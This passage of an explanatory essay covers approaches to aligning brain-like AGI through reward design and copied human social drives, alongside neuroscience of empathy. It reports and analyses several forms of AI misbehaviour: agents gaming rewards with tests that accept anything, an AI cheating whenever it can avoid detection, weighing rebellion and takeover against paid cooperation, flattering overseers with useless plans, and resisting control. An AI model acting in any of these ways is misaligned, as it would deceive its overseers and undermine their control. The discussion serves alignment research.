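Programmers could also reward each step of the work instead of waiting for the result. Google DeepMind researchers have studied a method of this kind called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). Suppose a programming agent writes tests in its first step and code in its second. If it is rewarded when the code passes, it can earn the reward by writing tests that accept anything. Under MONA, an overseer judges the tests by how useful they seem, and the agent gets no credit for that step if the code passes later, so it gains nothing by writing tests that accept anything.

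Byrnes agrees that this makes AI safer, but thinks it would make AGI too limited. The overseer can only approve steps that seem sensible at the time, so the agent will rarely find plans that go beyond the overseer's understanding. Silver and Sutton see finding such plans as a major attraction, while the MONA researchers see it as a danger. A project could accept the limitation for tasks that people understand well, but competition would give companies a reason to relax it.

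Paul Christiano has said he is most optimistic about reward functions that get smarter along with the agent. AI assistants could check far more work than people can, and each generation could help supervise the next. Byrnes once argued that an AI would slide from small deceptions to large ones, but he now accepts that good assistants might prevent this. He still expects them to miss some cheating, which would train the AI to want to avoid getting caught. *Foom & Doom 2* also concludes that using AIs to supervise other AIs is unlikely to help much with brain-like systems.

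A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* replied that honesty might be the better policy if cheating was rarely safe. Suppose the office AI uses effort worth 0.1 points on each job to check whether it can cheat safely, and cheating earns 5 points more than honest work. If it finds a safe chance in one job out of 100, the average gain is 0.05 points per job, which is less than the effort of checking, so the AI would do better to be honest without checking. If it finds a chance in one job out of ten, the average gain is 0.5 points and checking is worthwhile.

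The commenter compared this to friendship, where someone who only pretended to care about their friends would eventually give themselves away, and added that an AI's overseers could see everything it did and perhaps read its thoughts. Byrnes answered that it is easy to keep two stories in mind, as people do when they discuss both a television character and the actor. He thinks most people find lying tiring for emotional reasons that would not apply to a ruthless AI. As AIs become faster, looking for chances to cheat will also take them less time.

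The commenter also argued that people became kind because their ancestors had to convince others that they were good allies, so similar pressure might make AIs kind. Byrnes replied that evolution selected the human reward function itself. Programmers normally write an AI's reward function by hand, and training then changes only the agent. They could try many reward functions and keep those that produced the kindest agents, but they would need a test that a ruthless agent could not pass by pretending to be kind.

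### Paying risk-averse AIs

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose a safeguard in case alignment fails. Developers would train AIs to prefer a small, likely gain to a large, risky one, and then pay them to cooperate. An AI that wanted to make paperclips could spend its wages on paperclips, so it would have something to lose by rebelling.

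They recommend a form of risk aversion that stays the same however rich the AI becomes, and they leave its exact strength open. In their running example, the AI values wealth of w dollars at

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This value, or utility, is 0 for no money, 0.63 for $100 and 0.99 for $500. It always stays below 1, so even the whole universe is worth only slightly more to the AI than $500.

Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and gets nothing if it fails. Suppose it also thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. Its choices are worth:

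rebel: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

cooperate: 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x))

A payment of about $394 makes cooperation the better choice. Spread over time, with future payments discounted by 10% a year, this comes to about 10 cents a day. An AI that valued every extra dollar equally would want more than half the universe. Even if training produced an AI that was 10,000 times less risk-averse, $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, would be enough.

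No payment will work if the AI thinks it is more likely to win a rebellion than to receive its wages. Forethought accepts that this may be true of extremely powerful AIs. Thornley and MacAskill hope that developers can first pay weaker AIs to reveal that they are misaligned and to help with safety research.

They think risk aversion may be easier to train than good values, because programmers can offer an AI bets with known odds and calculate exactly which choice to reward, and because a rough tendency would be enough. But programmers can only afford small bets, so the AI has to apply what it learns to a choice about whether to take over the world. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on low-stakes choices and then offered it astronomically high stakes.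 Thornley, who took part, said the training carried over well but far from perfectly. The choices were imaginary, so this is much weaker evidence than a real opportunity to take over would provide.

In an online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, Byrnes argued that the scheme would not help with work that people cannot check. Suppose a company asks a risk-averse AI how to stop a more powerful AI from destroying everyone, and pays $500 if it likes the plan. The AI could rebel, with a 50% chance of success. It could offer a pleasant but useless plan, collect the $500 and face disaster later. Or it could offer an honest plan that would work, but if people rejected it, the AI would get no money and still face disaster. The honest plan is worse for the AI than rebellion unless people are more than 50% likely to accept it. The $500 makes the useless plan more attractive but doesn't improve the honest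 plan relative to rebellion.

Thornley replied that the company should pay the wage whether or not it likes the plan, as long as the AI does the work and no one catches it doing anything suspicious. It could add a bonus years later, if people survive and conclude that the advice was good. An honest AI would get the $500 in any case and have some chance of the bonus, so honesty would be better than both flattery and rebellion.

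His reply works in theory, but the incentive is very small. The $500 wage already gives the AI a utility of 0.9933, and a 30% chance of a $500 bonus raises its average utility by only 0.002. An AI that calculated perfectly would still choose honesty, but a real AI with roughly the right preferences might care more about pleasing people today. A lower wage would make the bonus matter more, but it would also make rebellion more tempting.

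Byrnes also argues that payments work only while people control what the AI can get. An AI that is free to run businesses around the world has other sources of income, so an offer of $500 means little to it. If people keep it confined and require their approval for every plan, they may reject good plans they don't understand. The scheme therefore suits a brain-like AGI in a laboratory better than one a company has released to earn money.

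Another commenter thought AIs that take risks might be safer, because they would try to take over early, fail, and give the world clear evidence of the danger. Thornley answered that an AI would try only if it had a real chance of success, perhaps more than 1%, so developers would have to accept that risk to get the evidence.

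## Finding the brain circuits behind human social instincts

Byrnes thinks innate social drives keep most people from being ruthless. If he is right, programmers who want to give an AGI similar drives need to know how the human ones work. He has been trying to work this out since 2019 and now has a detailed proposal, though much of it is untested.

### How a hardwired circuit could reward a friend's happiness

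Suppose Anna has made soup for her friend Ben and is pleased that he likes it. In Byrnes's model, her pleasure depends on a reward from her hypothalamus and brainstem. But her cortex learned "Ben is happy" as an unlabelled pattern, so her genes can't connect it directly to a reward circuit.

A thought assessor could bridge this gap for the canteen because it was trained on taste signals. But Anna's body produces no signal of whether Ben is enjoying his soup, so there seems to be nothing to train an assessor on. Asterisk's essay relates this to the symbol grounding problem, cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's term for the question of how abstract symbols get connected to things in the world.

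In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, the thirteenth post of his series, Byrnes admits that there may be no solution, in which case the cortex probably doesn't learn from scratch. But he thinks simpler animals show how a solution could work. About 13 to 16 hours after hatching, a gosling learns to follow its mother. Byrnes suggests that a crude detector in its brain responds to anything roughly mother-like, even a boot or a box, and trains an assessor to recognise whatever the gosling is looking at. The assessor then stops learning, and a hardwired circuit can use its output to reward the gosling for staying close. A commenter objected that a frozen assessor would become less accurate as the gosling's representation of the world changed. Byrnes thought this possible, and describes his account of goslings as casual speculation.

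### From Ben's smile to Anna's reward

Byrnes set out his proposal for people in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). It begins with simple detectors in the brainstem that respond to faces, voices, touch and the way people walk. When Ben comes in, Anna's detectors turn on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). An assessor learns to predict this flag, so the flag can also come on when Anna merely thinks about Ben.

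Anna's brain also needs a way to recognise pleasure. Whenever she enjoys something, her cortex represents the feeling, and her hypothalamus and brainstem produce a pleasure signal. Another assessor learns to predict the signal from the cortex's representation. This association is useful, though it seems trivial, because Anna's cortex uses the same concept of pleasure when she thinks about other people. The assessor can then translate that concept into a signal her hypothalamus can use.

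Normally, Anna's sense of how she feels has to match the signals from her body. Byrnes proposes that the flag makes her brain ignore those signals for a fraction of a second. If Ben is smiling at that moment, his smile activates her concept of pleasure, and the assessor responds as if she were pleased. Because the flag is on, her hypothalamus can treat the response as information about Ben.

Byrnes calls this a "transient empathetic simulation". It is fast and involuntary, and Anna doesn't have to share Ben's mood or imagine being him. Her hypothalamus receives information only about what he seems to feel. If she imagined that he was looking at a saxophone, her hypothalamus couldn't use that information.

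The assessor must not learn during this moment. Otherwise, because Ben's smile doesn't come with a pleasure signal from Anna's own body, it would gradually stop responding to him. Byrnes therefore suggests that it learns only while Anna is paying attention to her own body. Other assessors track how Anna herself feels around Ben. If he were a bullying boss, the sight of him might make her tense even when he was relaxed.

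A further circuit turns Ben's apparent pleasure into a reward for Anna. Whether the reward is positive or negative depends on whether her brain treats him as a friend or an enemy. Its size depends on her arousal, a brief burst of alertness that reflects how important the encounter feels. Byrnes gives no equation, but a simple version would be:

reward = friendliness × arousal × how good the other person seems to feel

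Suppose Anna's friendliness towards Ben is 0.8, her arousal is 0.5 and his pleasure is 0.5. Her reward is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the soup burns his tongue and his pleasure drops to −0.5, her reward is −0.2. If they have just had a bitter argument and her friendliness is −0.8, the burn gives her a reward of 0.2.

The same circuit can make Anna want Ben's approval. Eye contact increases arousal, and when Ben looks at her he is probably thinking about her. If he looks up and smiles at her, her arousal might rise to 1, which would double her reward to 0.4. She therefore learns to want Ben to be pleased with her, as well as wanting him to be happy. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds:

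| | Ben is not thinking about Anna | Ben is thinking about Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Anna sees Ben as a friend | **Sympathy Reward:** she is pleased that he likes the soup. | **Approval Reward:** she is pleased that he is impressed with her. |
| Anna sees Ben as an enemy | **Schadenfreude Reward:** she is pleased that he burned his tongue. | **Provocation Reward:** she enjoys making him angry with her. |

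Byrnes is very confident about the detectors and assessors, and fairly confident about the brief simulation. He calls his accounts of particular social drives speculative and "oversimplified at best". He has also changed some details, and now thinks people want approval from anyone whose opinion feels important, rather than mainly from those they admire. In May 2026 he posted a third version of the proposal as a preprint, also called *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026).

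He expects people to have many other social drives with their own circuits, including ones for play, love and being feared. For example, Asterisk's essay describes his theory that a circuit in the hypothalamus produces laughter when a person detects slight danger but is otherwise safe. That would explain why babies laugh at tickling and peekaboo, and why adults laugh when nervous.

### Looking away, pride and punishment

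Sympathy Reward doesn't always make people kind. If Ben is in pain, Anna can relieve her own discomfort by helping him or by looking away. She could also convince herself that he is fine, that he is unimportant or that he deserves the pain. Some people avoid sympathy by not seeing the other as a person. The circuit can also respond to things that have no feelings, such as teddy bears.

Byrnes thinks it is harder to explain why people don't always look away. Part of his answer is that people like to imagine others admiring their compassion. In his model, a thought alone can trigger a reward, so Anna can get a little Approval Reward whenever she imagines how she looks to someone she respects. He guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day and experience it as pride. This could explain why many people follow social norms when no one is watching.

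A commenter pointed out that Approval Reward doesn't explain why people began to punish those who break harmless norms, such as rules about clothes. Punishing others wins approval only if people already see punishment as a sign of good values. Byrnes suggested that people first got angry with those who made life worse for them, and that everyone then learned that anger at a behaviour shows dislike of it. A person could then impress an honest friend by getting angry with a liar.

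These explanations fit everyday experience, but that is weak evidence for the model because Byrnes designed it to fit such experience. Animal experiments provide a more independent test.

### Parenting, aggression and loneliness in mice

Virgin male mice usually attack pups, but fathers look after them. In 2014 Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified cells at the front of the hypothalamus that were active when males or females cared for pups. Destroying these cells made mice of both sexes worse parents. When the team used light to switch the cells on in virgin males, the males stopped attacking pups and groomed them instead.

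Another part of the hypothalamus controls fighting. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression*, a review, reports that males stopped attacking each other when experimenters silenced this area. When experimenters activated it, males attacked females and even objects. *Ventromedial Nucleus of the Hypothalamus Neurons Under the Magnifying Glass* adds that activity there increased as two males approached a fight and decreased as a male and female approached mating.

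These experiments support Byrnes's view that small groups of hypothalamic cells can organise social behaviour. The Transmitter's *Cracking the neural code for emotional states* reports that these cells also encode the intensity and duration of an emotional state, so they may do more than turn a behaviour on or off. But a mouse can recognise a pup or a rival by smell, so neither experiment shows how a hardwired circuit could respond to another animal's feelings.

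Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, looked for a social need that works like hunger. They separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days, then put pairs back together for ten minutes. In all six strains they tested, mice that had been alone longer spent more time interacting. The effect was strong in one strain, moderate in three and weak in two. In the most sensitive strain, an hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days.

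The team found one group of cells in the hypothalamus that was active while a mouse was alone and went quiet when it had company. A second group did the opposite. When the researchers activated the first group in ten mice that already had company, they sought more contact. In another test, eight mice avoided a chamber where light activated the same cells, which suggests the activity feels unpleasant. Silencing the cells in eight isolated mice before a reunion made the mice less eager for contact.

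This is good evidence for an innate social drive, and the differences between strains suggest that genes affect its strength. But the mice satisfied the drive through touch, which the brain can detect directly, so they didn't need to know how their companions felt.

### Responses to another animal's anger, pain and fear

*Hypothalamic neurons that mirror aggression* (2023) comes closer to what Byrnes proposes. Taehong Yang, Nirao Shah and colleagues recorded cells in the aggression area of the hypothalamus while two male mice fought and a third watched through a transparent divider. Almost the same set of cells was active in the fighters and the watcher, according to Stanford Medicine's *Mirroring aggression*. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that the cells also control aggression. Mice needed them to fight, and activating them made mice threaten even their own reflections.

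The watching mouse may have recognised the others' aggression, or it may just have become aggressive itself. Bai notes in *Scientists Discover Mirror Neurons in Mice and Find They're Tuned to Aggression* that the team didn't study how watching a fight affected the observers. In *Mouse Brain Cells Activate When They Witness a Fight*, Careaga quotes an outside scientist who doubted that the cells were mirror neurons, because most evidence links this brain area to producing behaviour. The scientist also suggested testing female mice. Byrnes avoids the term "mirror neuron" because he has a very low opinion of most research on the subject.

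Rodents also respond to each other's pain. In 2006 researchers at McGill University gave mice injections that caused stomach pain. The mice writhed more when they could see a cagemate in the same pain, but not when they could see a stranger. In 2010 a Korean team had mice watch others receive electric shocks. The watchers froze although they received no shocks, and froze less when the researchers inactivated their anterior cingulate cortex, an area near the front of the brain.

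A Dutch group reported in 2019 that some cells in the cingulate cortex of rats responded both when the rat was in pain and when it saw another rat get a shock. This fits Byrnes's model well, because he guesses that one of the assessors for a person's own feelings is in or near the cingulate cortex. But an animal that freezes when its neighbour is hurt may only be afraid that it will be next. To test the friend-or-enemy circuit, researchers would need to check whether an animal finds another's pain unpleasant to watch if the other is a friend, and pleasant if it is a rival.

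### Whether rodents mean to help

*Exploring rodent prosociality* traces much of the recent research on helping to a 2011 experiment by Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues. They put a rat in a tube with a door that only a rat outside could open. Of 30 rats whose cagemate was in the tube, 23 learned to open it, compared with 5 of 40 rats given an empty tube or one containing a toy. In a 2014 follow-up, rats freed strangers of their own strain but not strangers of an unfamiliar strain. Rats raised from birth with another strain later helped that strain and not their own, so rats must learn which others to treat as friends.

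An animal can help another without caring how it feels. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice* concludes that what looks like rescue comes from the mice's interest in the restraint tool. Byrnes also accepts that his circuit isn't needed to explain why rats help. For example, a freed rat might make a happy squeak that other rats might simply find rewarding.

In 2025 researchers at the University of Southern California reported that mice groomed unconscious companions and bit their mouths, and that more than half pulled out the companion's tongue. When the team put a small ball in the unconscious mouse's mouth, the other mouse removed it in about 80% of cases. Another 2025 study, *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*, found that such treatment helped anaesthetised mice wake up, through a connection between the tongue and the brain.

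In *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, Arakawa (2025) questions whether the mice intended to revive their companions. They might have been curious, or trying to relieve their own distress. An unconscious mouse is also an odd case for Byrnes's model, because it shows no pleasure or pain for another mouse to simulate. A built-in response to a motionless companion would explain the behaviour more simply.

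Mice do respond to companions that are awake and suffering. *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice* describes how they groom distressed companions and lick their injuries, which can reduce the pain. This behavior offers a better test of Byrnes's circuit because researchers can vary how much pain the companion seems to feel and whether the two mice get along.

### How to find the circuits in people

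Shah thinks people may have the same aggression cells as mice, but no one has shown this. Ordinary brain scans can't pick out small groups of cells in the human hypothalamus, and researchers can't silence those cells in healthy volunteers. Human social behaviour also depends much more on learning and culture than mouse behaviour does. We can reasonably expect some shared hardwiring, since the hypothalamus is evolutionarily very old. But Byrnes's brief simulation and friend-or-enemy setting are conjectures even in mice.

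He suggests starting with a detector that is relatively easy to find, such as the one for faces. Researchers could trace where its cells send signals, then study each target to see whether it is the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. The cells for this flag should respond to the sight, sound and touch of another animal, and perhaps to reminders of an absent one. Researchers could then look for cells that receive both this signal and one about pleasure or pain, and check whether silencing them changes how an animal treats its friends and rivals.

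*Excerpts from my neuroscience to-do list* (2025) lists some cheaper projects. Byrnes would like more reviews of research on cell groups involved in social behaviour. He also suggests adapting a method that Tadross and colleagues developed to compare the human and mouse hypothalamus. They used it to study obesity, but others could use it to check whether people have counterparts of the mouse cells for parenting, aggression and loneliness.

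A connectome, or complete wiring diagram, would show all the possible targets of a detector at once. Byrnes thinks a mouse connectome is possible within years and even a human one could be ready before AGI, with enough funding. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would cost billions of dollars. E11 Bio, a non-profit developing new mapping methods, hopes to reduce this to about $100 million.

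A project might not need to map a whole human brain. Estimates of the volume of the human hypothalamus range from about one to four cubic centimetres, or two to eight times the volume of a mouse brain. If human tissue cost the same to map per cubic centimetre as mouse tissue, mapping the hypothalamus would cost $200 million to $800 million at E11 Bio's target price. Mapping the brainstem would add to this. A wiring diagram would also miss some signals, because hormones and chemicals such as oxytocin can affect cells that have no direct connection. Nor would a diagram of one brain show when its cells are active or how other people's brains differ.

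Byrnes wants researchers to understand these drives long before anyone works out how the cortex learns. He complains that the cortex gets far more research, especially from neuroscientists interested in AI.

### Testing the model on personality

Some people care much more about what others think of them than about whether others suffer. Byrnes thinks these people have low arousal, so they barely react to a stranger's voice in the distance but still react to eye contact. The circuit behind their social instincts would then be active mostly when someone is thinking about them, so they would learn to want approval more than they learn compassion. He thinks many autistic people show the opposite pattern, because they react strongly to people in the background but find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it. He also thinks some sociopaths have such low arousal that both drives are weak.

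Researchers could test this cheaply by measuring people's pupils, which widen with arousal within about a second. They could measure each person's pupils during eye contact and again while that person watched someone who was unaware of being watched, then use the difference to predict how the person would behave. Byrnes expects thrill-seekers and extraverts to want status more than they feel compassion, but he hasn't checked. In September 2026 he wrote that he had begun comparing his theory with research on personality but hadn't got very far.

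The predictions need to come before the results, because the model can explain almost any personality afterwards. One reader told Byrnes that they badly wanted people to like them but felt almost no concern for others. He suggested that they might feel concern without noticing it, or might have learned to shut it out because it was too painful. Either could be true, but similar explanations would also make the model fit a person with the opposite traits.

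Some other results would count strongly against the proposal:

- Researchers find the cells behind the "thinking of a conspecific" flag and silence them, but animals go on helping friends and avoiding rivals as before.
- The brain doesn't reduce its attention to the body during eye contact. Researchers could look for this in people by measuring how strongly the cortex responds to each heartbeat.
- The assessors that respond to an animal's own pain play no part in its response to another's pain.
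- An animal's concern for a friend fades as it learns that the friend's pain doesn't hurt it.

Byrnes could adjust the model after any one of these. He already suspects that some of the signals he describes may not correspond to separate groups of cells.

### Empathy without a special circuit

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who has also worked in neuroscience, thinks empathy could develop without a special circuit. In a 2023 essay that Byrnes quotes in *Against empathy-by-default*, Millidge argues that empathy is a natural result of how brains learn what is rewarding. On this view, if Anna has learned that burning her tongue is bad, and her cortex represents Ben's burnt tongue in a similar way, she will find Ben's burn bad too.

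Byrnes agrees that this can happen at first but expects the feeling to fade. Suppose Anna's brain initially gives Ben's burn a value of −0.4 because it resembles her own. Each time he burns himself, nothing happens to her tongue, so her brain corrects a fifth of the error. The value shrinks to −0.32 after one burn and to about −0.04 after ten. People easily learn to tell similar things apart, which is how someone can like feta but hate tofu. Byrnes's own model avoids the problem by switching learning off at the right moment.

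Millidge's account might still hold despite this objection if other people's pain often had bad consequences for the observer. Ben may complain, or be unable to help with the washing-up, so Anna's brain would have some reason to keep treating his burn as bad. But she would then have little reason to care about a stranger she would never meet again. An experiment could test this by letting an animal watch another in pain many times, with no consequences for itself. If its concern persisted, that would count against Millidge's account, though a decline could also mean that the animal had become used to the sight.

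Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, proposed the preference fulfilment hypothesis in 2023. He suggests that people predict each other's behaviour by simulating what others want, and that an innate motivation makes them value those outcomes for people they care about. This differs from Sympathy Reward when someone wants an unpleasant experience. If Ben is miserable while training for a marathon, Sympathy Reward makes Anna want him to stop, whereas preference fulfilment makes her want him to finish. In Byrnes's model, she would encourage him mainly because she wants his approval or thinks of herself as a supportive friend.

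Sotala's hypothesis explains more directly why people respect others' wishes, but it makes the grounding puzzle harder. Anna's hypothalamus may have a signal for pleasure, but it is unlikely to have one for finishing a marathon. Sotala would need a mechanism by which a hardwired drive could use a simulated preference. Byrnes limits his hypothesis to feelings, which makes his circuit easier to build, though learning must then account for more of human kindness.

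Jacob Cannell, whose 2022 essay *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* discusses altruism in brains and AI, puts more emphasis on empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can influence its future. If Ben has four actions that reliably lead to four different outcomes, his empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If someone locks him in a room where all four actions lead to the same outcome, his empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. An altruist who valued other people's empowerment would try to keep their options open, even without knowing exactly what they wanted.

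Cannell agrees with Byrnes that evolution needed a way to connect innate drives to learned concepts, and he thinks crude built-in detectors help the brain find the right concepts. Their models differ mainly in whether the altruist ends up caring about the other person's feelings, as in Byrnes's, or their empowerment (the options open to them), as in Cannell's. For example, drugging Ben could increase Anna's Sympathy Reward but would reduce Ben's empowerment. But people often want to comfort a friend whose options they can't improve, which Byrnes's model explains more easily.

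Other researchers attribute human values and social thinking mostly to culture. Millidge has argued that human values are mostly abstract ideas that people learn through language and from each other, with innate rewards supplying only a rough starting point. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes proposes that people's specialised mechanisms for processing social rules are products of cultural evolution rather than genetic inheritance.

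Byrnes can accept much of this, since he doesn't think genes contain any particular norms. Approval Reward could make people adopt whatever their friends admire, such as honesty or baggy jeans. But he disagrees that the wish for approval is itself learned. He points out that children want admiration from a very young age, even when it brings them nothing else, and that adults would be thrilled to learn that Tom Hanks admired them, even if an obscure official could do more for their careers. He also believes the wish exists in every culture but is much weaker in some psychopaths.

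None of these observations rules out early learning. Babies depend on adults for food and comfort, so they could learn that approval is valuable long before they can talk. The large differences between individuals could also come from different experiences or general differences in how people learn. If culture explains most of people's concern for others, mapping the hypothalamus would still be useful, but researchers would also need to study how children acquire that concern from the people around them.

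## Giving an AGI social drives, and whether it could then be trusted

Even if researchers fully understood the brain's social circuits, programmers would still have to choose between two approaches to building an AGI. In the approach Byrnes calls "controlled AGI", they would decide exactly what the AGI should try to do, such as designing a better solar cell without harmful side effects, and shape its reward function and training around that goal. In the approach he calls "social-instinct AGI", they would give the AGI an edited set of human social drives and let it form its own goals as it gains experience.

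The programmers of a controlled AGI would know what it was supposed to want, but no one has yet built a general intelligence that reliably wants what its designers chose. Social drives at least already lead many people to behave well. Byrnes is more optimistic about giving an AGI social drives, though he recommends research on both approaches. Programmers could also combine them. For instance, they could give social drives to an AGI built for one task, in case its training fails in a way they didn't expect.

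The human example would be enough if the AGI resembled people in every respect. But it would probably have no human body or childhood, its programmers would have copied the circuits imperfectly, and it might have ten times as many artificial neurons as a brain could hold. To predict its character, the programmers would need a detailed theory of how drives and experience combine to produce a person's values, and no such theory exists yet.

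### What programmers would have to build

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes writes that the AGI must have concepts of human feelings, and that the code that calculates its reward must be able to recognise them. He considers three ways to achieve this. Programmers could give the AGI feelings of its own and copy the way he thinks the brain applies them to other people. They could let it watch a lot of video, then inspect its world model and label the concepts it has formed. Or they could write the concepts by hand, though Byrnes doubts that this makes sense, because the difficult part is connecting a feeling such as embarrassment to all the faces, voices and situations that reveal it. He leans towards the second method. All three would be easier with a detailed model of human emotions, but he doesn't know how to get one soon.

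The AGI must also use these concepts when it meets or thinks about people. Ordinary machine learning can already provide detectors for faces and voices, and a small reward for paying attention to people would encourage the AGI to use the concepts.

Finally, the AGI's thoughts about people's feelings must produce rewards. Video can train Sympathy Reward, because the AGI can see that someone on the screen is in pain, but not Approval Reward, because that person isn't reacting to the AGI. To train Approval Reward, Byrnes suggests conversations in which a person sets the AGI a problem and is pleased when it finds the answer. Programmers could choose whose approval counts by using software that recognises particular people, which Byrnes notes is more control than parents have over whom their teenagers admire.

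### Which drives to leave out

Byrnes would leave Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward out of an AGI. In his model, programmers could do this by making the AGI treat everyone as a friend. If Anna's friendliness towards Ben could never fall below zero, she would get no pleasure from his burnt tongue, even after an argument. He thinks an AGI could stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims, without needing spite.

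An AGI might recognise other people's feelings by briefly simulating them with its own, so if it had never felt spite, it might not understand a spiteful person. Byrnes suggests that programmers might have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training, or find another way for the AGI to recognise it.

He also thinks the human drives behind play, loneliness, lust and the wish to be feared are of no use for alignment. But he concedes that if a single AGI ended up deciding the future, anything missing from its values might be missing from that future too. An AGI that felt no connection to laughter or love could do lasting harm even if it were kind.

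### How an AGI might come to take pride in honesty

Byrnes wants the AGI to be honest out of pride in being honest, and he describes two ways this could happen. In the "person-first" way, the AGI admires someone, whom he calls Hugh, and wants Hugh's approval. If Hugh values honesty, the AGI may learn to value it too. In the "desire-first" way, the AGI already enjoys something related to honesty. For example, an AGI with an innate dislike of confusion that enjoys understanding things would enjoy listening to people who explain things clearly, come to admire them, and take pride in being like them.

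Byrnes prefers the desire-first way. Hugh might approve of an honest answer or a flattering one, so the AGI could learn to seek his approval by any means that works. Seeming honest is also easier to learn than being honest, because Hugh reacts immediately to how the AGI comes across. Programmers could try to stop the relevant learning after the AGI became honest but before it discovered flattery, but Byrnes doubts that honesty would come first.

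The desire-first mechanism is speculative. Byrnes used to think it depended on a mistaken belief that other people share one's interests. An intelligent AGI would soon correct that belief and might then lose its pride. He now suspects that the brain mixes up different thoughts in a way that learning more would not correct, but he is unsure of the details. He based the idea partly on his own dislike of confusion and his urge to share what he has worked out, and he admits that he may be drawn to an AGI that resembles him. He also says he would never have proposed such a convoluted mechanism without people as an example.

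### Artificial empathy in small worlds

Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has built several simple agents that help others. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, based their test on a Chinese story about a boy, Sima Guang, who smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. Their agent moves around a small grid. It earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for each step. The programmers don't directly reward it for saving anyone or penalise it for smashing vats. Instead, the agent calculates its total reward as

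(task reward − α × damage + β × benefit to the other person) ÷ ((α + β) / 2)

The weights α and β control how much the agent cares about damage and about the other person. To estimate the benefit, the agent invents many random goals and learns from experience how well it could achieve each one from different positions. It can't climb out of a vat, so it learns that being inside one is bad for most goals, and it assumes the same is true for anyone else in a vat.

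Suppose freeing a person raises their average score by 0.6, the damage to the vat counts as 0.1, and α and β are both 5. Smashing the vat then gives a reward of (−0.01 − 0.5 + 3) ÷ 5, or about 0.5. Reaching the goal gives only about 0.2, so the agent will make a detour to save someone.

Tong and colleagues tested different versions of the reward in six layouts. These are some of the results:

| Layout and measure | Task reward only | Task and empathy | Task, empathy and damage |
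|---|---|---|---|
| Empty vat on the shortest route: vats left intact | 3.8% | 0.7% | 99.2% |
| Person in a vat on the shortest route: people saved | 98.7% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Person in a vat off the shortest route: people saved | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The agent with only a task reward nearly always saved the person when the vat was in its way. Anyone who saw only that layout might have thought the agent was kind. The researchers say their environment isn't complex enough and that the agent doesn't understand human morality. Their measure of benefit is closer to Cannell's empowerment than to Sympathy Reward, because it depends on what people can do, not how they feel.

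The group has also modelled empathy that starts from an agent's own pain. *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* (Feng, Zeng and Lu, 2022) describes an agent that experiences its own emotions before it learns to share those of others. *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea with a network of spiking neurons. When this agent is in danger, its colour changes from green to red, and it learns to connect red with its own distress. Seeing another agent turn red then activates the same neurons, which suppress a simulated dopamine signal. The signal recovers when the agent rescues the other one.

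The researchers varied how strongly the distress neurons fired. At 95% of the maximum, the agent helped in every episode once training had settled. At 70% it helped in five to nine out of ten episodes, and at 20% or less it never helped.

Zhao and colleagues also paired the agent with one that pretended to be in distress half the time. In ten trials, the agent gave real help 124 times, fell for the pretence 63 times and finished its own task only four times. It stopped falling for the pretence when it could also check whether the other agent was really in danger. They acknowledge that this defence worked because the deception was so simple.

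In another test, a Nao robot called out "Stop it!" when someone bent another robot's arm. The researchers fed the other robot's joint signals straight into its network, so it didn't recognise the injury by sight. The agents in the grid had a similar weakness. Their rewards depended on an outward sign, so painting a distressed agent green, if they could have done it, would have been rewarded as much as rescuing it.

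*Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) examines a network with two hidden layers of 17 neurons each. One neuron that promotes helping combines signals that respond to distress in either the agent or its partner with signals that distinguish the agent's distress from its partner's. This loosely resembles what Byrnes thinks the brain must do, but this account of the neuron is an interpretation of a few connections in a tiny network.

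Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argued in *Science Robotics* that an AI that understands feelings without sharing them could become sociopathic. They called for AI that is itself vulnerable and can fully empathise. Kingson Man, who co-wrote the article, and Naoto Yoshida tested a similar idea in simple simulated worlds where agents had to keep their energy within a healthy range. The agents helped a hungry partner when its hunger directly affected their own well-being, but not when they could only observe its condition.

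This supports the claim that knowing about someone's distress is not enough to make an agent care. But vulnerability could also make an AGI dangerous, because it would give the AGI a reason to resist human control, as a dislike of a low battery would for LeCun's agent.

An agent that helps everyone is easy to exploit. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with agents that give some of their reward to others and adjust each gift according to their relationship with the recipient. This makes sense among equals, but an AGI that was generous only to useful partners might lose interest in people once it no longer needed them.

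None of these experiments shows how a powerful AGI would behave. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) was also a simulation study with no human participants. The agents in these small worlds couldn't think about their programmers, let alone plan to deceive them.

### Hinton's "maternal instincts"

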